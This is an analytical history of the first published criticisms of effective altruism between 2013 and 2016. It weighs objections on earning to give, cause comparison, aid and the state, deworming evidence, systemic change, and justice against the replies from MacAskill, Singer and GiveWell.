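# The first critics of effective altruism, 2013 to 2016

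## What effective altruism claimed by 2015, and the first objections

Effective altruism is the idea that people should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can, and the movement built on that idea. It grew out of two small groups in the late 2000s, finance workers in the United States and philosophers at Oxford. By 2015 it had its own charity evaluator, a careers service, a giving pledge with 1,000 members and the support of a Facebook co-founder's foundation. Many of its members gave to health programmes in poor countries, while others had turned to farm animals or threats to humanity's survival. Published criticism began in 2013.

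### From Singer's pond to a movement

The argument behind effective altruism dates from November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote an essay about what people in rich countries owed them. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* appeared in 1972, and Giving What We Can reprints the text in *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Singer argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. For example, if you walk past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, you ought to wade in even though it will muddy your clothes.

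The principle takes no account of distance or of how many other people could help, so a stranger in Bengal has the same claim as the child in the pond. Singer rejected the reply that nobody owes more than £5 because the relief fund would have enough if everyone gave that much. Not everyone does give £5, he answered. Giving is therefore a duty rather than generosity, which we may praise but not require, and it is wrong to buy new clothes to look well dressed while others starve. Singer also complained that people had not written to their representatives or demonstrated in the streets.

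Singer said little in 1972 about how to choose between one relief fund and another. The new organisations took up that question.

GiveWell came first, and began with eight friends in the finance industry who spent their spare time trying to work out where to donate. The private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they knew. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former co-workers and began researching charities full time. GiveWell recommends a handful of charities, drawing on randomised controlled trials, which assign a programme by chance so that researchers can separate its effect from other influences.

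Giving What We Can dealt with how much to give. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, launched it in November 2009 with a colleague, William MacAskill, and its members promise at least 10 per cent of their income to cost-effective charities. It counted 64 members after a year. The University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015) records that membership passed 1,000 in July 2015, and it has since passed 11,000. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011 to do for careers what GiveWell did for donations; the name refers to the number of hours in a working life. The two organizations together made up the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford.

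Large sums came through Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011 Good Ventures and GiveWell set up a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to look beyond global health for problems that were important, neglected and tractable. The project applied cause neutrality, the principle of choosing which problem to work on by expected good alone and switching when the evidence changes. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. For most of those years it worked mainly as what Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) calls "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures.

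### The method, in MacAskill's numbers

MacAskill set out the reasoning for a general audience in *Doing Good Better* (2015). The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, an opponent, gave one of the clearest short accounts of it in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), where she worked through the book's calculations before attacking them.

The unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which equals one year of life at full health. A year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4. For example, a 40-year-old with AIDS might live five more years without treatment. The drugs would raise the quality of those years from 0.5 to 0.9, which is worth 2 QALYs, and add another five years at 0.9, worth 4.5, for a total of 6.5. Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 would raise the quality of 50 years from 0.4 to 1, which is worth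 30 QALYs. The cure for blindness therefore does more good for the same money, unless it costs more than about 4.6 times as much as the drugs.

The weights come from what people report about their own lives. Srinivasan pointed out that dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who do not need dialysis guess 0.39. Dialysis may be less bad than healthy people imagine, or the patients may have forgotten how much better life was before. The estimated value of a kidney programme depends on which number is used, and the calculation cannot determine which is right.

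QALYs measure a benefit. To decide what a particular person should do, MacAskill added two steps, the first of which is to think at the margin. Marginal value is the good done by one more unit, such as one more doctor or one more pound, as opposed to the average. Gregory Lewis, a British doctor whose story appears in MacAskill's book, had tried to measure the difference for medicine, and described his results to Stafforini in *How can doctors do the most good?* Dividing the health gains from medical treatment by the number of doctors gives an average of about 2,250 healthy years per career, or 80 lives. Lewis then compared countries with more and fewer doctors to see what one extra doctor adds where there are already many, and got 400 to 800 healthy years, which he put at 20 to 30 lives. But countries with more doctors also tend to have more wealth, better sanitation and better schools. Correcting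 for these differences reduced the estimate to about 200 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or six lives. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost, so a good programme averts DALYs where it would gain QALYs. Lewis thought even six lives was too high, because doctors share the work with nurses, cleaners and laboratory staff.

An additional doctor does more good where doctors are scarce, but how much more is uncertain. Srinivasan reports MacAskill's estimate that a doctor does about a hundred times as much good in a very poor country as in Britain. Lewis, talking to Stafforini, guessed a factor of ten or so for a career with an organisation like Médecins Sans Frontières. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save?* puts the benefit of one more doctor at 14 DALYs a year in India and 2.5 in the United Kingdom, a factor of five or six. Some of the gap between these estimates arises because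 India is not among the poorest countries. It seems safe to say that an extra doctor does more good in a poorer country, but not that the difference is a hundredfold.

MacAskill also subtracts the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one had not acted. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a 40-year career. If that doctor had stayed at home, somebody else would probably have taken the post and saved most of the same people. If the replacement would have saved 250 (an illustrative number), the first doctor's impact is 50 lives.

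A financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets, gives $2 million in total. At MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life, that saves around 580 people, and MacAskill assumed that nobody else would have saved them. On these figures, the financier does more good than the doctor, and far more once we account for the person who would have taken the doctor's place.

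This is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. It was the movement's best-known idea. The journalist Dylan Matthews had introduced many American readers to it in May 2013 with "Join Wall Street. Save the world," a Washington Post profile of Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old programmer at a high-frequency trading firm who lived with three roommates and gave his money to the Against Malaria Foundation. The article put the cost of saving a life at $2,500, so $2 million would save 800 people. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts it at $5,500 for the same charity's nets in 2022 to 2024, so the same sum would save about 360. Some of that rise is inflation. At the later figure, the financier saves only slightly more people than the doctor, who saves 300, and the case for finance rests almost wholly on the claim that someone else would have done the doctor's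 job.

MacAskill at first also used replacement to argue that the harm a banker does is morally irrelevant, because another banker would have done it. By 2015, Srinivasan reports, he and 80,000 Hours had backed away from this "replaceability thesis". There is good economic reason to think that a person who goes into banking adds to the number of bankers and does not simply displace one. MacAskill stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm, and 80,000 Hours steered people towards hedge-fund trading, consulting and technology start-ups. If a new entrant to medicine also adds to the number of doctors, then the figure of 300 lives should be reduced by less than MacAskill's comparison assumed. According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, the organisation's wider move away from earning to give and towards research, advocacy and policy work came in about 2015.

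### The objections of 2013

David Brooks, a *New York Times* columnist, responded to the Trigg profile within days, in a column that the Las Vegas Sun reprinted. He had three worries. The first was that people come to resemble those they work with, so a donor at a hedge fund may slowly care less about malaria. The second was that people who train themselves to value distant strangers as statistics may lose the capacity for affection towards those nearby. The third was that a person who works only to fund good outcomes becomes "a machine for the redistribution of wealth". Brooks offered no evidence for the first worry, though a survey of donors could test it. The third would apply even if every donor stayed committed, because it is about the purpose of a person's life.

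A broader attack came later that year from inside the charity world. Ken Berger was chief executive of Charity Navigator, which rates charities on honesty and management but does not judge which causes matter most, and Robert Penna was a consultant to it. In *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism*, Berger and Penna (2013) objected to "weighing causes and beneficiaries against one another", which they renamed "defective altruism". They did not object to donors looking for the best organisation within a cause.

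Berger and Penna took their main example from Singer. A donor can provide one blind American with a guide dog or, for the same money, cure up to 2,000 people of blindness in developing countries, and Singer had called the choice clear. They also cited Eric Friedman, who in *Reinventing Philanthropy* compared a well-funded American children's hospital with a hospital in Angola that lacked resources. Berger and Penna thought both hospitals were worth supporting. They called it "charitable imperialism" to tell donors to the American hospital that they had chosen wrongly, because doing so treats one's own cause as just and other people's as a waste of money.

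Berger and Penna then asked who would pay for the needy at home, medical research, small local charities and the arts if everyone gave this way, and who would run the charities if the most committed people all went into finance. GiveWell's advice, however, is about where the next dollar should go, given what everyone else already funds, so it would change long before the arts lost all their funding. Singer had faced the same kind of argument in 1972 with the £5 donors. Berger and Penna also predicted that giving would become centralised, with experts deciding where the money goes because few donors know enough to make the comparisons themselves. The reply about the next dollar doesn't address this worry, because giving could become centralised even if only some donors joined, provided they deferred to the same evaluators.

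MacAskill replied in the same magazine, the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, with *What Charity Navigator Gets Wrong About Effective Altruism*. He asked readers to imagine a fire in which they can save either a family of five trapped in one building or a $20,000 painting in the next. He argued that anyone who saved the painting out of a passion for the arts would have made a moral mistake, and he could find no relevant difference between that person and a donor who gives $20,000 to a gallery when the same sum would save several lives.

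MacAskill had also e-mailed Berger and Penna to ask what they meant. They accepted as essentially right a summary of their view that said one person's interests cannot be weighed against another's. That position is very hard to hold, because it would rule out most of health policy, as well as triage, in which nurses treat a heart attack before a cough. Penna made a milder claim in the comments under the original article, that which cause to support is a matter of conscience and nobody else should call it unworthy. MacAskill answered that we leave people alone in choices that affect only themselves, but a lifetime of donations decides whether tens or hundreds of others live. He allowed that some comparisons have no answer, such as whether to rescue one's spouse or one's child, but said the hard cases are no reason to give up on the easy ones.

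The reply refutes the claim that causes cannot be compared. But the burning painting does not settle the example that most angered Berger and Penna, a choice between two hospitals that both treat patients whose lives are in danger. To answer it, MacAskill also needs the premise that everyone's interests count equally wherever they live, so that money should go where it helps most. He states that premise and illustrates it with a choice between curing pneumonia and curing a mild headache, which few would dispute, but he does not defend it against someone who thinks that compatriots have a special claim.

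On 2 December 2013, Ben Kuhn, who ran an effective altruist student group at Harvard, published *A critique of effective altruism*. He wrote it as a "hypothetical apostasy", an exercise he borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which you make the strongest case you can against your own firmest belief. Kuhn (2013) accepted the movement's principles but accused its members of not following them. He wrote that they were "pretending to actually try", meaning that they picked an option that looked acceptable by the movement's standards and then stopped thinking.

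Kuhn's best evidence was that the money went to global health. GiveWell's three top charities all worked in that field because, according to Kuhn, it was the only one with enough data for GiveWell to say anything very useful. But good data is not evidence that a cause is the best one, and less rigorous arguments favoured preventing existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), promoting vegetarianism or opening borders. Kuhn also asked why the Gates Foundation, with $60 billion behind it and a strong interest in malaria, had not already funded the Against Malaria Foundation. If a large funder would have bought the nets anyway, the 580 lives credited to MacAskill's financier must be reduced in the same way as the doctor's 300.

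The rest of the essay criticised the movement as a group. Kuhn wrote that its members demanded great rigour in choosing charities but chose their careers on gut feeling. He said most were white, well off and trained in philosophy, mathematics or computing, and were too quick to dismiss the charge that they imposed a Western idea of the good on the people they helped. He named communism as the nearest historical precedent, another movement of philosophers and technocrats who expected reason and planning to end poverty. As a modest remedy, he proposed adding a principle of self-awareness to those of altruism and maximisation.

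Some readers thought Kuhn had been too easy on his own side. One commenter on his blog found it suspicious that an introspective person had prescribed more introspection. In a note added to the LessWrong copy of *A critique of effective altruism*, Kuhn conceded that the piece was not quite an apostasy and said he had settled on more moderate and more plausible criticisms. A follow-up post, *Another critique of effective altruism*, criticized the impression that simple, shallow analysis is enough to pick a high-impact career or charity. Neither post questioned whether doing the most good was the right aim. If anything, Kuhn's complaint about causes pushed the movement away from bed nets and towards the speculative work that outside critics would soon find hardest to accept.

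### The main texts of 2015 to 2017

- July 2015: *Boston Review* published a forum that opened with Singer's essay *The logic of effective altruism* (2015). HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* names the eleven respondents: Daron Acemoglu, Paul Brest, Angus Deaton, Iason Gabriel, Leila Janah, Larissa MacFarquhar, András Miklós, Rob Reich, Jennifer Rubenstein, Emma Saunders-Hastings and Catherine Tumber. Kuhn, in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, thought their replies perhaps the most thorough criticism the movement had received. The magazine added Clough (2015), *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, on 14 July.
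- August 2015: Dylan Matthews, by now at Vox, reported from a conference of effective altruists at Google's headquarters, where talk of risks from artificial intelligence had crowded out poverty.
- September 2015: the *London Review of Books* published Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better*.
- 2016: Gabriel's paper "Effective Altruism and Its Critics" appeared online, and in print in 2017. It weighs the objections about justice, method and systemic change one by one.

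## The objection that poverty is a political problem

Many of the critics of 2015 thought that people stay poor because of how their own governments and rich countries treat them. They thought effective altruists misunderstood the problem when they described a death from malaria as something a donor can prevent for a few thousand dollars. They believed that systemic change, meaning change to laws, institutions or economic arrangements, would help most, rather than aid that leaves those arrangements alone.

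### Aid and the state

Angus Deaton, a Princeton economist who won the Nobel prize that autumn, put the case most bluntly in the *Boston Review* forum, calling it "an illusion that lives can be bought like cars". Estimates of the price of a life come mostly from randomised trials, which rich people usually run on poor people. A trial can show a programme's immediate effect in the place where researchers tried it, but it leaves out the wider setting and the unintended consequences, including the effect on a country's politics.

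Deaton thought politics mattered most. He wrote that the Ebola epidemic had confirmed that "lack of money is not killing people". He blamed disorganised health systems that governments neglect, and people's well-founded distrust of those governments and of foreigners. He argued that aid can make this worse, because rulers who receive it have less need to listen to citizens. In Rwanda, for example, President Paul Kagame became a favourite of donors by providing health care for mothers and children. Deaton called this "farming" children, because more of them live and in return Kagame gets support for an oppressive government. He therefore told students who wanted to help that they should go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade, trade deals that benefit only drug companies, and tariffs that hurt African farmers.

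Some of this is overstated. Deaton himself calls the failing health systems "underfunded", so money is at least part of the problem. GiveWell writes in *Lookback* (2025), a review of its grants in India, that it thinks some people go without bed nets because national malaria programmes are short of funds. In his reply at the end of the Boston Review forum, Singer pointed out that Deaton had earlier called the case for aid against HIV/AIDS or smallpox strong. The Rwandan example is harder to dismiss. If health aid helps to keep an oppressive government in power, it does harm that a count of surviving children leaves out. But Deaton did not estimate that harm, or say how much of it comes from charities that hand out nets rather than from official agencies, which give far more.

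Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that charities could weaken the state by doing their work well. He compared them to vigilantes, whom people may welcome at first before asking why they should pay for a police force. If outsiders provide health care, he argued, citizens have less reason to trust the state or monitor it, and the state may find it harder to develop its abilities in other areas. He thought the danger was greatest where relations between state and society are already bad, as in Pakistan, Nigeria or Haiti.

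*Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, by the philosopher Antonin Broi, quotes a version of this argument that explains how charity could reduce pressure on the state. Broi attributes to J. Kissel the 2017 argument that the most discerning poor people are also the most likely to lobby the state for better services. When a charity opens a clinic, they switch to it and the government no longer hears their complaints. Acemoglu said that none of his own objections would have much force if effective altruists remained "a small, marginal tribe". His objections are therefore a warning about the movement's growth, and have little bearing on whether one more donor should buy a bed net.

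### Who takes part, and what a calculation can price

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein objected that the movement left out poor people who were fighting their own poverty. Singer describes an effective altruist as a fairly rich person who gives to strangers. By that description, a poor woman who spends all her time and money getting her own community out of poverty cannot be a member. Rubenstein thought this broke the rule "Nothing About Us Without Us", which social movements from Poland to South Africa had used for decades. She also disliked Singer's comparison between a donor and someone who kicks open the door of a burning building, because she thought it encouraged donors to see themselves as saviours. She proposed a database of effective social movements, especially in poor countries, that want outside support.

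Singer replied that nobody forces poor families to accept cash from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives them money without conditions, or tells them how to spend it. That answers a complaint about paternalism, but Rubenstein was asking who sets the movement's priorities. GiveWell later used a survey of people in Ghana and Kenya who resemble those its programmes serve, as a staff member explained in a comment under *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* (2022). Respondents cared more about saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell had assumed, and GiveWell changed its weights accordingly. They could therefore affect GiveWell's calculation, but this gave them far less influence than leading the movement would.

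Srinivasan complained that effective altruism is politically conservative. She listed causes of misery that MacAskill's book does not address, including debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour, and wrote that the movement "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it". She conceded that its principles do not rule out radical causes, and that effective altruists ought to support an anti-capitalist revolution if that would do the most good.

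Srinivasan doubted that effective altruists could ever calculate the value of working for radical political change. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into electoral politics. He estimated that one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become a Member of Parliament, made a conservative guess at the resources an MP controls, and put the expected value of her running at £8 million. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If he simply multiplied the two estimates, he was valuing a seat in Parliament at about £240 million. Srinivasan asked what the expected value of becoming a revolutionary would be. Calculating it would require the probability of an "unrecognisably different world" and a value for that world, when even the people living in it might want different things. There is no record of past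 attempts from which to estimate that probability, as MacAskill did for MPs.

I think it's right that nobody can estimate what a revolution would do, but that means the critics can't be confident that working for one would do more good than buying bed nets. Many reforms are much easier to assess. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, cites estimates that trade protectionism costs people in the poorest countries around $100 billion a year and illicit financial flows another $25 billion. On those figures, a campaign with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the protectionism would have an expected value of $100 million a year.

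Gabriel thought effective altruists were badly placed to run such a campaign because of their cause neutrality. The abolitionists and the civil rights movement began as small groups committed to one moral goal. That commitment gave them time to become experts and refine their message, and won them supporters who admired their integrity. They also kept up the pressure when the odds looked bad, so they noticed openings that others would have missed. A movement that changes its priorities with the evidence may give up too soon, and can look "skittish" to outsiders.

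These are famous successes, however, and we would also need to know how many groups pursued one goal for decades without success. Cause neutrality is also compatible with long commitments, since a donor can choose a cause by expected good and then fund it for twenty years if persistence is part of what makes it work. Gabriel himself recommended a division of labour, in which effective altruists would ally with committed campaigning groups where their goals overlap.

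### The deworming dispute

Deaton's best example of disputed evidence was Deworm the World, a charity that helps governments treat schoolchildren for intestinal worms. GiveWell ranked it fourth among its top charities, but the latest review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles medical research, reached an unfavorable conclusion about deworming. Deaton thought the most likely explanation was that deworming works better in some places than others, depending on things like climate and how people dispose of human waste. Singer replied that Deaton had not mentioned GiveWell's explanation of why the review did not directly challenge its recommendations.

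Singer's wording matches GiveWell's *New Cochrane review of the effectiveness of deworming* (2012), but that post mostly defends a different charity, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. That charity treated children for both schistosomiasis and soil-transmitted worms, and Cochrane had excluded studies of the combined treatment. GiveWell said that Deworm the World did some treatment for soil-transmitted worms alone, so the review might affect whether GiveWell recommended it. GiveWell began recommending it in 2013. After Cochrane updated its review in July 2015, GiveWell reported in *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* that its own overall assessment had not changed.

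GiveWell could hold this position because its case for deworming depended largely on evidence of higher income later in life, which came from a follow-up to a trial in Kenya. It had reservations about that trial, which took place when flooding had made worm infections unusually common. But the pills are so cheap that even a small chance of large gains in income could justify them.

Researchers have continued to disagree about the health benefits of deworming. In *Cochrane Reviews on Deworming and the Right to a Healthy, Worm-Free Life* (2015), de Silva, Ahmed and colleagues objected to Cochrane's conclusion that treating all children does not improve average nutrition, haemoglobin, school performance or survival. By 2019 the rival estimates were nearly the same. According to *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Cochrane put the average weight gain at 0.11 kg (95 per cent confidence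 interval −0.01 to 0.24), while another team put it at 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24). Because only Cochrane's interval includes zero, the two teams could report opposite conclusions from almost the same estimate.

A Campbell Collaboration review, *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, used individual data on 31,945 participants in 19 trials. It found little effect on nutrition or cognition, though children with heavier infections may benefit more. Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis and public policy*, found significant health benefits and judged mass treatment cost-effective. Two of them, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, had run the original Kenyan trial.

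GiveWell has moved away from deworming. In August 2022 it removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities, which it now reserved for programmes with a high likelihood of substantial impact. It said its view of deworming had not changed, and continued to fund it from another fund. By May 2025 it no longer considered deworming a high priority, saying that it lacked high confidence in the value of continued treatment and that the grants took a lot of staff time for the small sums involved (GiveWell, 2025). In Kenya the share of children with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from about 32 per cent in 2012 to about 6 per cent in 2021–22, so GiveWell provided one final year of funding there, for 2027. It continued to support four states in Nigeria, where infections are more common.

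GiveWell's review of about $10 million in Indian grants, published in January 2026, is no more certain. GiveWell's best guess is that the money did 8 times as much good as its benchmark, below its threshold of about 10, but the range runs from 2 to 16. Surveys that the charity supported found large falls in worm infections, while government surveys found much smaller ones, and GiveWell could not explain the difference.

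Deaton was right that the evidence on deworming was in dispute, and probably right that the benefit depends on the place. GiveWell now takes location into account in its decisions. This doesn't show that deworming was a waste of money, and we can't determine whether poverty is a political problem from a dispute about weight gain.

The Indian grants are relevant to Acemoglu's worry because the charity worked through a government programme. State officials told GiveWell, with the charity's staff present, that they relied on its monitoring data and that the health and education departments would not meet without it. This could mean that the charity had strengthened the state or made it dependent. Kenya may be a better test. GiveWell gives a 65 per cent chance that the government will do some deworming with its own resources in 2028 if outside support ends.

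### Would effective altruists back reform if it did more good?

Singer's general answer to the political critics was that effective altruists will work for large-scale reform if it has a higher expected value than bed nets. Evidence that another strategy works better therefore cannot refute effective altruism, he argued, "because effective altruists will then adopt that strategy".

Ben Kuhn called this move the "slippery utilitarian". He agreed that nobody can refute the bare principle this way. But effective altruism is also a group of people who reach a rough consensus about what the principle requires, and that consensus can be wrong. Deaton and the others argued that the group had overlooked promising strategies. To answer them, Singer needed either to show that the strategies were worse than they looked or to admit that the group had made a mistake.

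Singer's more substantial reply was that sometimes we do not know the root causes of poverty, and sometimes we know them but cannot change them. In those cases, he argued, treating the symptoms is the best we can do, and it still saves lives and preserves people's sight. This is a good defence of bed nets for a donor who has no promising reform to fund, but it doesn't show that there are no such reforms.

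Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours answered the charge more directly in July 2015 by listing political work that effective altruists were already doing. The Open Philanthropy Project was funding work on immigration, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy. Others were campaigning for open borders, advising the British government on aid, or lobbying for laws to protect farm animals. Wiblin also named reforms he considered promising, including a crackdown on illicit financial flows, one of the two problems that Gabriel later put a figure on. He said the movement first focused on health because researchers had started where the evidence was strongest.

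The list shows that effective altruists did engage in politics, but it gives little indication of the scale of that work, and much of it concerned policy inside rich countries. Deaton and Acemoglu cared most about structural approaches to global poverty. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy also wanted to look into these approaches, but had decided it did not yet have the staff.

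Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the movement, thought it should be wary of doing more to pursue systemic change. In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), he distinguished struggles against nature, such as curing disease, from struggles against other people, such as raising the minimum wage. If some effective altruists raised $10 million for the Democrats and others raised $10 million for the Republicans, neither party would gain an advantage, and $20 million that could have healed the sick would be gone. Most effective altruists would probably take the same side, but Alexander doubted that they would pick the right side much more often than other clever people do. He noted that many of the best-educated people of the 1920s admired the Soviet Union. Friedrich Engels practiced an early form of earning to give when he worked at a Manchester firm to support Karl Marx,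 and Alexander thought the result was mass murder.

After reading the comments, Alexander added a note at the top of the post saying he was no longer sure he agreed with the first part, which contains those arguments. The example of the two parties is weak against Deaton's proposals, since few altruists are likely to raise money for tariffs on African farmers. The risk that political reforms will backfire is more serious, but it varies a great deal between reforms, and Deaton's complaint about Rwanda is that health aid can backfire too. Alexander stood by the second part of the post, where he warned that politics would split the movement and put off recruits, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this.

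### Campaigns that achieve nothing until they succeed

Broi asked whether effective altruists would recognise a good political campaign. Their usual method assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the more money a problem already receives, the less good the next dollar does. Some campaigns may instead have increasing returns, changing nothing until they reach a critical mass and a great deal after that.

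In this example, two donors have the same amount to give. Each can buy bed nets or pay half the cost of a campaign for a new law. A campaign that only one of them funds achieves nothing. The numbers below are Broi's, multiplied by 100 and expressed as lives.

| What the donors do | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Both buy nets | 100 |
| One buys nets, one funds the campaign | 60 |
| Both fund the campaign | 200 |

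If both donors are buying nets, neither has a reason to switch alone, because the number of people saved would fall from 100 to 60. A donor who considers only what the next dollar will do keeps buying nets, although the two could save twice as many people by funding the campaign together. A single donor could also set money aside until there was enough for the whole campaign, but someone who always funds the best opportunity available now would never do so.

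Broi acknowledges that donors rarely know where the threshold is, and that this can remove the problem. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at any level of spending up to the full cost. Half the money then has a 50 per cent chance of saving 200 people, which is worth 100 lives in expectation. Under this assumption, one donor who switches raises the expected total from 100 to 160, and the ordinary method gives the right answer. Effective altruists can also talk to one another and pool their money, and a foundation with billions of dollars can pay for many campaigns by itself. Broi's argument therefore applies to campaigns with a fairly well-known threshold that is too high for any one funder, and he does not claim to have found one.

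### The principle and the grants

Most of these exchanges leave the principle of doing the most good intact. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, concluded that no version of the political objection is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. He also pointed out that reform takes a long time, so putting it first means passing over people who are poor today to help different people later. The philosopher Richard Chappell has argued that if critics' total evidence suggests that working for systemic change is the better bet, we should work for it under the principles of effective altruism, and if it does not, the critics have no grounds for preferring it.

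The dilemma defeats the claim that effective altruism cannot support systemic change, but it does not answer Kuhn's question of whether effective altruists have read the evidence correctly. In *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, Rubenstein (2016) argued that a movement so concerned with consequences should be judged by its own, including unintended ones. Its evaluators say they are open to anything, but in practice they favour health programmes and cash transfers, whose effects are easier to measure. She thought effective altruists could fix this by accepting less certainty. She was less hopeful about the tendency she found in both Singer and MacAskill to see the world more in terms of individual needs and welfare than power and exploitation.

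GiveWell has accepted less certainty in some of its grants. It funds public health advocacy because the potential benefit is so large, even though the work may achieve nothing. In 2021 a little more than a third of its grant money, about $190 million, went to programmes outside its top charities, including work to reduce lead exposure. But its largest areas are still the kind that Deaton complained about. In 2025 malaria programmes received the most money, followed by vaccination, treatment for malnutrition and safe water (GiveWell, 2026).

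The critics' description of GiveWell's priorities is therefore still largely accurate. To show that those priorities are a mistake, the critics would need to identify a reform that would do more good per dollar than malaria prevention. Gabriel cites $100 billion as the gain from ending trade protectionism, but a donor would also need to know what a campaign would cost and how likely it is to succeed.

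## The objection that the method leaves out justice and personal ties

A donor could accept all of GiveWell's estimates and still think that effective altruists count the wrong things. Gabriel and Srinivasan both made objections of this kind. Gabriel was mainly concerned with whether the people who receive help get fair shares and have any say in the matter, while Srinivasan was mainly concerned with the person who gives it, who also has friends and a working life.

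### Gabriel's five choices

Gabriel distinguished a thin version of effective altruism from a thick one. The thin version is the claim that we should do the most good we can with a substantial part of our spare resources, and that careful analysis of evidence can tell us how. It leaves open what counts as good, so people with very different moral theories can accept it. The thick version adds that good outcomes are those with less suffering and fewer early deaths, that we should always maximise total welfare, and that we should compare programmes with tools such as randomised trials. Gabriel aimed his objections at the thick version. He admitted that not every member held all these beliefs, but thought they explained many of the movement's judgments. He also concluded that the movement as a whole deserved support.

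To show what the thick version leaves out, Gabriel invented five choices for a donor. In "Two villages", two communities in different countries need help and do not know about each other. The donor can split the money equally, or spend it all in one village and produce slightly more welfare in total. Effective altruists care about inequality when it causes resentment or lets one group dominate another. Neither can happen here, so under the thick version the donor should spend everything in one village. Someone who values equality for its own sake will object that people should not miss out because of where they were born. Gabriel uses the case only to show that the more equal choice can produce less welfare. It is artificial, because money usually does more good for people who have not yet received any, so splitting it would usually increase welfare too.

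"Ultra-poverty" is closer to decisions that donors really make, such as whom to offer small loans. One programme helps literate men in cities to escape extreme poverty. Another works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are worse off but harder to help, and it does less for total welfare. Suppose the urban programme produces 1,000 units of welfare and the rural one 800. Effective altruists who count every unit equally will choose the urban programme, and if they always do so, they will systematically neglect the poorest people. A donor who gives priority to the worst off would give more weight to their gains, and should choose the rural programme if a unit for the rural group counts for more than 1.25 units for the urban group.

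"Sweatshop" is about rights. In the example, factory work has lifted many people in a country out of poverty, but workplace accidents have killed some of them. A group of charities asks for money to campaign for safety laws that would also reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel believed that most effective altruists would refuse, even if they had no other way to do good with the money, because MacAskill had argued that poor people are better off with sweatshops than without them. If workers have a right to protection from dangerous conditions, then the wages other people earn do not justify these deaths. Gabriel offered no evidence for his prediction, and it does not follow from MacAskill's argument. A country can make its factories safer without closing them all, and an effective altruist would want to know how many deaths the laws would prevent and how many jobs they would eliminate.

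In "Medicine", the donor chooses between two national HIV/AIDS plans. One spends all the money on condoms, which prevent more harm for the same money than antiretroviral drugs. The other spends 90 per cent on condoms and 10 per cent on drugs for people who already have the virus. The all-condom plan saves more lives, yet most of the governments and populations affected by the epidemic have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel thought one reason was that people value the hope of treatment if they fall ill. This hope makes their lives feel better and helps them tackle problems they might otherwise give up on, but DALYs don't measure it.

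"Participation" is about self-determination. Villagers need a water and sanitation system to get rid of parasites. National contractors would build a better system than the villagers would with outside help. But there is value in people choosing their community's path and making something through their own effort. They may also look after the system for longer and learn skills they can use again. An evaluator who inspects the system on the day it opens will miss these benefits.

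### Does the thick version describe the movement?

Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, denied that the method leaves out justice and personal ties. They argued that the movement is much broader in its ethics, causes and methods than utilitarianism applied to global health. A 2015 survey cited by a commenter on the paper offers some evidence for this, since 56 per cent of effective altruists identified as utilitarian and a large minority did not. Singer had already told Gabriel that there was "no party line" on whether justice has value in itself, although Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had said that justice did not interest him as an end in itself.

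A movement can have varied members and still give advice that counts only welfare. Halstead and colleagues said Gabriel had not shown that the movement's recommendations rely on utilitarianism, and a reader replied that they had not shown the opposite. Halstead and colleagues' best argument was that bed nets do well by the standards of people who care about equality or the worst off. Gabriel reports a similar point from Nick Beckstead, a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project: nets help some of the world's poorest people, save children who would otherwise die in infancy, and infringe nobody's rights. The same reader complained that nobody had worked out what people with these values care about and then ranked charities accordingly. Another reader pointed to a research group under the physician Ole Norheim that was working on fair priorities in health care.

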